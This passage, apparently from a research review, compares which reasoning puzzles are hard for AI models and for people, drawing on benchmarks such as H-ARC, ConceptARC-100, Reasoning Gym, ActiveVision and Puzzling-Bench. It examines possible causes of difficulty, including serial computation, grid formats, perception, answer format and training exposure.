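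Misses on individual words are better evidence that people and models differ. About 91% of people found "data", but the models missed it 94% of the time across all settings. "Papa", "ammo" and "illicit" show similar gaps. Tuck and Verma suspect that models are less likely to produce words with unusual or repeated letter patterns, but they haven't tested this explanation.

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six multiple-choice tasks covered mathematics, picture patterns, reasoning about other people's beliefs, mental rotation of shapes, sentence understanding and vocabulary. Each child saw only some of the items, so the children's results came from Rasch-type statistical models.

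Here, tasks that were hard for children tended to be hard for the models too. Better models matched the children more closely, though never as closely as one random half of the children matched the other. The remaining gap came mainly from vocabulary, where the models did very well, and mental rotation, where all of them were close to guessing. Agreement was weaker within tasks, where item-level correlations were mostly positive but small. Children were relatively better than the models at addition and worse at fractions.

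This is the reverse of the Stanford pattern, but floors and ceilings affect both levels. Mental rotation has two answer options and most other tasks have four, so a model that guessed everything would score 50% on rotation and 25% on vocabulary, and rotation would look like one of its easiest tasks. Part of the improvement in better models may come from guessing less. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics item in the analysis correctly, so their correlations on that task are undefined.

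Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 language models per dataset. The correlations between these estimates and what they call human-based measures of difficulty were mostly weak or absent. The highest were 0.56 for answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. In MATH, however, the correlation for the number of steps was −0.08.

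They conclude that models and people find different questions hard, but their data can't show this because it doesn't include success rates or solving times from people who attempted the questions. Instead, they use school grade levels, expert ratings, and counts of words, characters or steps. A science question written for ten-year-olds, for example, may be harder for an adult than one written for older pupils. The study is better evidence against using such labels in place of testing.

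### People on ARC tasks

*H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024) is the largest dataset of human performance on ARC-style puzzles, covering 1,729 people and all 800 public tasks in the original corpus. On average, people solved 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the evaluation tasks. The best AI systems were far behind when the study appeared in September 2024, but the best systems now score over 96%, well above the average person.

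These averages are more reliable than estimates of human difficulty for any single task. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, University of Hong Kong, 2026) reanalyzes 400 of the tasks and uses 4,091 human attempts, or about ten per task. A success rate from ten attempts has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, which is large enough to make the difficulty order of many tasks uncertain.

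The reanalysis compared the time people spent on each task with the reasoning length of five models from 2025. The rank correlations were 0.16 to 0.30, well below the within-family averages in the Stanford study. One likely reason is that the models failed most of the tasks. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, for example, solved 20 of the 400, so its token counts mostly measure the length of failed attempts.

Among people who attempted the same ARC task, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones, perhaps because some people gave up early. When several models attempted the same task, however, the failed attempts had traces about 26% longer than the successful ones. A hard task can therefore produce both short human times and long model traces. Comparing only correct answers, as the Stanford researchers did, avoids this problem, but only for puzzles that both people and models usually solve.

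## Why some generators are hard for most models

The seven cases used different puzzles, models and measures, so this table compares them only roughly.

| Case | Hard for most models | Easy for most models | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-TGI grid rules | Most rules, for 2025 models | About 35 of 200 rules, for the best open model | Strong in charts, but without a published correlation |
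| ConceptARC-100 | Count, Order, Same and Different | Center | 0.72 to 0.93 with the best model for six of the other seven reasoning models; 0.19 and 0.43 for two small networks |
| Reasoning Gym and NOLLI | Games and spatial layouts in text; Yacht Dice and Causal DAG | Algebra, arithmetic, geometry | Similar broad categories, but the order depends on the settings |
| RELIC grammars | Many rules, long strings | Few rules, short strings | Six of eight models, perhaps partly because they share a bias |
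| Hanoi and River Crossing | River Crossing with three pairs | Hanoi with five disks | Three 2025 models, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Pencil puzzles | 30×30 mazes; Heyawake, Shakashaka | Snowflake Sudoku; Norinori | Same order of three benchmarks for three October 2026 models; 0.21 to 0.55 with GPT-5 on 14 games |
| People and models | Maze for models, Arithmetic for people | Arithmetic for models | 0.76 to 0.88 between models; −0.51 to −0.32 with people |

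Generators that are hard for one strong model are mostly hard for the others too, at least where scores are far enough from 0% and 100% to compare. The cause is therefore probably something the models have in common, either in the puzzles they receive or in how companies build and train them.

The best way to test a suspected cause of difficulty is to change it while keeping the puzzle's rule the same. If the cause explains why some generators are harder than others, success rates should change much more on the hard generators than on the easy ones. If they change equally on all generators, the cause can explain low scores overall but not the differences between generators.

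### Serial computation and search

Each time a language model writes a token, it passes the text through a fixed stack of layers. A longer prompt adds more parallel computation but no more consecutive steps. If each step of a puzzle depends on the result of the previous one, a single pass may not have enough steps to solve it. Writing out the reasoning gets around this limit because each new token becomes input for the next pass.

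*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how writing out steps affects which problems a transformer can solve. According to the summary in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026), the main result is that if a conventional algorithm solves a problem of size *n* in *t*(*n*) steps, some transformer can solve it by writing at most *t*(*n*) tokens. Assuming standard conjectures about computation, transformers cannot solve some problems if they write too few tokens.

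*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on puzzles that look alike but differ in how much their steps depend on one another. Each puzzle lists a series of turns, drawn from a set of 60, and asks for their combined result. In one version, the turns work like those of a dial with 60 positions, so their order doesn't matter and the solver can add them up. In the other, they work like rotations of a solid object, so their order matters.

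Small transformers that wrote down the running result after every turn solved all the rotation puzzles, even with 128 turns. When the researchers replaced these written results with filler, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. At 128 turns, transformers trained to answer without written steps still solved the dial puzzles but could only guess on the rotation puzzles. Those with more layers could track more rotations, about 8 with two layers, 30 with four, and 110 with eight.

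The two versions have the same length and the same number of possible answers, so neither factor can explain the difference. If the networks had failed equally on both versions, that would have counted against the theory.

Larger models show a similar contrast. Tomlinson and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 three kinds of problem: whether a string has more ones than zeros, whether three numbers in a list match, and whether a path connects two points in a network. Without reasoning, the model's accuracy fell to chance as the problems grew. Even low-effort reasoning made it nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size. The model could find the largest number in a list, or check whether two sequences are equal, without reasoning.

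A limit on consecutive steps can't explain all of this. The theory's fixed-depth circuits include a component that tests whether most of its inputs are ones, so the first problem needs only one step. Tomlinson and colleagues propose a different limit, on how much information from the prompt a model can combine to produce one token.

The limits of a single pass also don't fully explain the results He and colleagues report for larger models. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 62% of puzzles with four rotations with reasoning, but no more than 3% without it. It did just as badly without reasoning on the dial puzzles, even though a single pass can solve them in principle and a two-layer network can handle four turns. Qwen3-32B probably never learned to do this kind of calculation without writing it down.

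The theory explains less about reasoning models. A model that writes thousands of tokens is no longer limited to one pass, so the theory doesn't rule out its solving a Sudoku or a maze. The theory shows how the amount of writing must grow with puzzle size, but not how many tokens a particular puzzle needs or whether the model will write useful ones. For example, when Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to count ones step by step in its answer, it often refused or jumped to a wrong total.

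Puzzles that require search are harder because the solver doesn't know in advance which steps are worth writing. In River Crossing, adding one seat to the boat removes the need to search, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could then solve the puzzle for 100 pairs.

More reasoning helps on many generators. Sileo and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on the 50 generators in their collection, Reasoning Core. At high reasoning effort, it scored at least 0.90 on 18 of them. On the same 18, it averaged 0.61 in instant mode, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model about five times as large, averaged 0.62 in that mode. This comparison slightly favours high effort, because the 18 were selected for Flash's high scores at that setting. Flash scored below 0.75 on 18 other generators even at high effort, so those may be hard for reasons other than a lack of written steps.

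### Grids read as text

Stojanovski and colleagues attributed the low scores on games and ARC-style puzzles partly to spatial layouts being written out as text. Writing a grid as text separates each cell from the one below it by a whole row, which is at least 30 tokens in the widest ARC grids if each cell takes one token. This should make rules about columns, diagonals or shapes harder than rules about single rows.

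*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the 400 ARC evaluation tasks, using text and images, and separated finding a rule from applying it. In the first test, a model saw the examples as text or as images, stated the rule, and then applied it to grids shown as text. In the second, the model found the rule from images and then applied it to grids shown as text or as images.

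| Model | Rule found from text | Rule found from images | Rule applied to text | Rule applied to images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 6.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25% | 38.75% | 38.75% | 23.75% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

Images helped the models a little with finding the rule. A gain of about three points on 400 tasks could be luck for any one model, but all three models improved. In one example, GPT-4o inferred from the text version of the grids that the rule was to pick the most frequent number, but from the images it correctly inferred that the rule was to keep the large connected blocks.

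Images lowered scores much more when the models applied the rule, by between 7 and 20 points. Zhang and colleagues observed that models confuse a cell in a large image with its neighbours. For the models tested, replacing text with images would have made ARC tasks harder overall. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may read images more accurately.

The best results came from using both images and text. The model found the rule from images, applied it to text, and then checked a picture of its answer against the examples. This raised o4-mini's score from 42.25% to 46.75% and Gemini's from 35.0% to 42.25%. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, although checking the answer as text instead of as an image helped less.

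These averages cover all 400 tasks, so they don't show whether spatial rules gained more than other rules. Swapping the rows and columns of every grid in a task could test whether reading order causes the difficulty. The puzzle would be equally hard in principle and just as long, but cells that were far apart in the text would become neighbours. If reading order is the cause, some rules should become easier and others harder.

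In *VisGym*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models four puzzles to solve move by move, shown either as images or as drawings made of text characters. GPT-5 did better with text on most of them, often with three to four times the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one puzzle, got worse on another and hardly changed on the other two.

Matchstick Equation, in which the solver moves matchsticks to correct a sum, reversed the pattern for every model. All of them did much better with images than with text. Wang and colleagues suspect that digits drawn in text characters were hard to read because their shapes and spacing were uneven. Changing the format can therefore change which puzzles are harder, even when the rules stay the same.

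The text format of a puzzle also affects performance. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) compared nine ways to write a grid and found that a poor choice lowered performance by about 10% relative to comma-separated rows of numbers. Compact formats, such as lists of coordinates for the coloured cells, did substantially worse. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of producing them, so models may have trouble with writing the answer as well as reading the puzzle.

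Training on pictures doesn't reliably help a model with grids in text. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) compared text-only models with four relatives that also accept images. All four did better at building structures from coordinates, but on navigation some did better and others worse.

Reading grids as text can't be the only reason spatial puzzles are hard. In the Stanford comparison of models with people, the models received images and still used the most tokens on mazes.

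### Counting and comparing objects

"Count" and "Same and Different" are among the three hardest concepts in ConceptARC-100 for nearly all the reasoning models. Both require the solver to find every object and distinguish it from the others. A model that does this badly will fail even if it understands the rule well.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a benchmark that tests this kind of looking. Each of its 17 generators draws an exact figure, such as a tangle of loops, and an image model redraws it as a realistic photograph, such as ropes on driftwood. The solver has to count things, follow a line or compare shapes. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 puzzles, so the photographs are clear enough for people to solve them.

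GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 10.6%, but solved no puzzles from 11 of the 17 generators. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. With only five puzzles per generator and so many zeros, the results are too sparse to rank the generators by difficulty. No family of tasks was easy. Pooling the six models' scores from the published table gives 8.7% for counting and similar scanning tasks, 3.3% for following lines and 5.7% for comparing shapes.

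The errors are more informative than the scores:

- On counting tasks, models missed a larger share of the objects as the true number grew.
- On three tasks that required following a path, they usually went wrong within the first two steps, and no run traced a whole path correctly.
- When comparing two panels, they mostly answered that nothing had changed. At medium effort and above, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference and never reported a false one. With reasoning off, it found 27% of the real differences but also reported 21% of the identical parts as different. This gives a sensitivity, *d*′, of only about 0.2, so it could barely tell the two apart.

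Zhang and colleagues then varied the amount of reasoning and the tools on the same images. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased the cost nearly a hundredfold but raised accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, so too little written reasoning is unlikely to be the main problem. Letting the model write and run its own image-processing code raised its score to 37.6%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 50.6% in the same way.

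Code helped most with comparing shapes, which a program can do by measuring them. It helped much less with following lines, and none of the three systems tested solved any tangled-loop puzzles. Some failed because the code misread shadows or textures and the model didn't detect the mistake in the resulting picture.

These results suggest that seeing is the obstacle in ActiveVision, but they don't explain the ConceptARC-100 scores, because models received those grids as text. Counting in text isn't always hard for a reasoning model. GPT-5.2 could nearly always tell whether a string of 101 digits had more ones than zeros, and Qwen3.5-27B did well on the "Count" grids in the original ConceptARC. On ConceptARC-100, models may instead struggle to work out which cells belong to the same object, or to draw the answer.

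An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving a model the same "Count" tasks along with a list of the objects in each. Finding the objects would be the hard part if the model's score rose sharply, but if the score barely changed, the difficulty would have to come from something else, perhaps the rule or the form of the answer. ActiveVision could use a similar control, since its programs already produce a clean drawing of every figure.

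### Answer length and format

Under exact-match scoring, longer answers are more likely to be marked wrong, even when the model has found the right rule. For example, about a third of the October 2026 models' answers to 30×30 mazes were malformed.

Tests of small models trained on ARC-TGI varied the output format and grid size while keeping the rule fixed. Two of the models scored higher on average when they wrote a Python program instead of the output grid, but the averages don't show whether the hardest rules gained the most. Changing the grid size also affected success, but training on larger grids removed much of the penalty.

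In ConceptARC-100, Qwen3.5-27B solved 83.3% of "Center" grids and 33.3% of "Count" grids. If the model applied the correct rule every time and made independent errors at the same rate in each cell, "Count" answers would need about six times as many cells as "Center" answers (ln 0.333/ln 0.833) to produce this gap. If the real difference in size is much smaller, answer length can't be the main cause.

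Scoring can mark an answer wrong even when its content is right. The solver in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* uses a tolerant program to recover grids from untidy replies, some of which a strict scorer would reject. The problem is larger with free-form answers. In *Puzzling-Bench*, a test of human-written riddles and puzzles, exact matching caught only 45% to 60% of the answers that the full scoring process accepted. A language model judged the rest by comparing them with the known solution.

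Evaluators could separate these failures by reporting how many answers were malformed, how many had only a few wrong cells and how many had a different pattern. If a generator stays hard when the model only has to fill in one cell or choose between finished grids, the difficulty doesn't come from writing out the full grid.

### Training exposure

A puzzle type may be hard only because it is rare in the training data, as Rush Hour puzzles probably are. Researchers can test this directly with Reasoning Gym, because its generators can produce unlimited practice puzzles.

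Stojanovski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small 2025 model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on one category of puzzles at a time, then tested it on others. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

| Category tested | Before training | After training on another category |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% (algorithms), 45.6% (games) |
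| Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% (algorithms), 6.8% (games) |
| Cognition | 11.6% | 24.9% (logic), 24.7% (games) |
| Games | 8.4% | 9.2% (algebra), 7.6% (logic) |
| ARC-style grids | 6.5% | 4.2% (algebra), 4.3% (games) |

Scores on algebra and geometry improved a great deal, while scores on games and ARC-style grids barely changed or got worse. Training within a category also helped little with games. After training on other games, the model solved 3.3% of the puzzles from an unfamiliar one, up from zero, which is five correct answers out of 150 over three runs on 50 puzzles.

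Some of the larger gains may come mostly from better answer formatting rather than better reasoning. The training also rewarded the model for formatting its answers properly, and Stojanovski and colleagues note that it learned this quickly. Before training, when the geometry score was below 1%, the verifier may have failed to recognize some correct answers. If so, practice on algorithms could have raised the geometry score by teaching the model the expected format.

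Sileo and colleagues trained an even smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, separately on puzzles from each of 95 Reasoning Gym generators, for 300 rounds each, with the correct answers supplied. Its reward reached at least 0.90 on 6 generators, including graph colouring, but stayed at or below 0.05 on 45, including counting prime numbers, where it stayed at zero.

If rarity were the only cause, practice should have brought the generators closer together. But the experiment is only a partial test. The model had 360 million parameters and little training, and it learned to give answers without working through the steps, so puzzles with many dependent steps may have been too hard for it. Some of the rewards may also be wrong. The researchers found serious defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 generators, including a scorer that gave full marks to any non-empty answer.

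Practice can still matter a great deal, since VARC improved on ConceptARC-100 with more examples of each rule. Public generators may therefore no longer measure how models handle novelty. Comparing a model's scores on published and fresh puzzles would reveal memorized answers, but not practice on other puzzles from the same program, because a model with that practice would do equally well on both.

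If a company has trained a model on a generator, the generator still measures how well the model solves that type of puzzle. To measure how well a model handles unfamiliar rules, evaluators need rules that developers couldn't train it on, such as those in a private generator. The two results can differ greatly, as they did for the small models trained on ARC-TGI, which solved almost none of the original ARC evaluation tasks.

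Using recent human-written puzzles avoids some of this problem, but scores on them are hard to compare with scores on older puzzles. All nine models in *Puzzling-Bench* did worse on puzzles posted after 1 May 2026 than on those from 2020 or earlier. GPT-6.1, for example, scored 66.7% on the newer puzzles and 76.7% on the older ones. The older puzzles may have been in the training data, but the newer ones may also be harder. Three of the models had training data running into June 2026, so novelty can't fully explain their lower scores. Old and new puzzles from a generator are easier to compare, because they come from the same program and should be equally hard on average.

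### Shared data and methods

Similar training data and methods could also give leading models shared weaknesses that have little to do with the puzzles themselves.

Models in *Puzzling-Bench* often fail the same puzzles. On the 193 puzzles that all nine models attempted without technical errors, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28% overall but 73% of those that GPT-6.1 failed. There were 17 puzzles that no model solved and about 50 that all nine solved. If the models had failed independently at their overall rates, the expected number of puzzles in each group would be less than one.

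Some puzzles are harder than others, and even models trained in completely different ways would tend to fail on the harder ones. Shared failures therefore don't show that the models solve puzzles in similar ways.

The models also seem to have different strengths. Together, the nine models solved 91% of the puzzles, while GPT-6.1 alone solved 77%. Claude Opus 4.8 added the most, solving 18 puzzles that GPT-6.1 had missed, even though Opus 5.5 had a higher overall score.

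Luck probably accounts for some of the gain. When the researchers gave GPT-6.1 and Opus 5.5 the same 215 puzzles again with identical prompts, each model solved 9 to 13 that it had missed the first time. A second run of GPT-6.1 could therefore have produced much of the gain from adding Opus 4.8. A fair test of how much models complement one another would compare the puzzles solved by two models with those solved by two runs of the same model.

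The hardest puzzle types seem to vary less between models than the easiest ones. Among the 12 most common labels, "enigmatic puzzle" was one of the two hardest for all nine models, and ciphers were among the three hardest for eight of them. Logical deduction was one of the two easiest for all five Claude models and Kimi K3, but GPT-6.1 did best on wordplay, riddles and rhymes. Some labels cover only 13 puzzles, so the exact order is uncertain. Training by the same company could explain why the Claude models have similar easy types, but not why the same types are hard for models from different companies.

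Better evidence would come from models with deliberately different training. Sileo and colleagues ranked the 95 Reasoning Gym generators by how much training on each one helped with other language tasks. The rankings for two sizes of SmolLM2 had 88% of generator pairs in the same order. For SmolLM2-360M and OLMo-1B, which is from a different family, the figure was 70%, compared with 50% expected by chance. These rankings measure usefulness for training, not difficulty, but they show that using models from only one family can make a ranking look more general than it is.

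The two networks trained from scratch on ConceptARC-100 ranked the concepts differently from Qwen3.5-27B, but they were also far smaller and had few examples to learn from, so the difference may not be due to pretraining on text. A stronger test would train two large language models of the same design on different text, one with many grid puzzles and one with almost none, and compare their difficulty profiles. If the profiles still matched, shared training data would be unlikely to explain the match.
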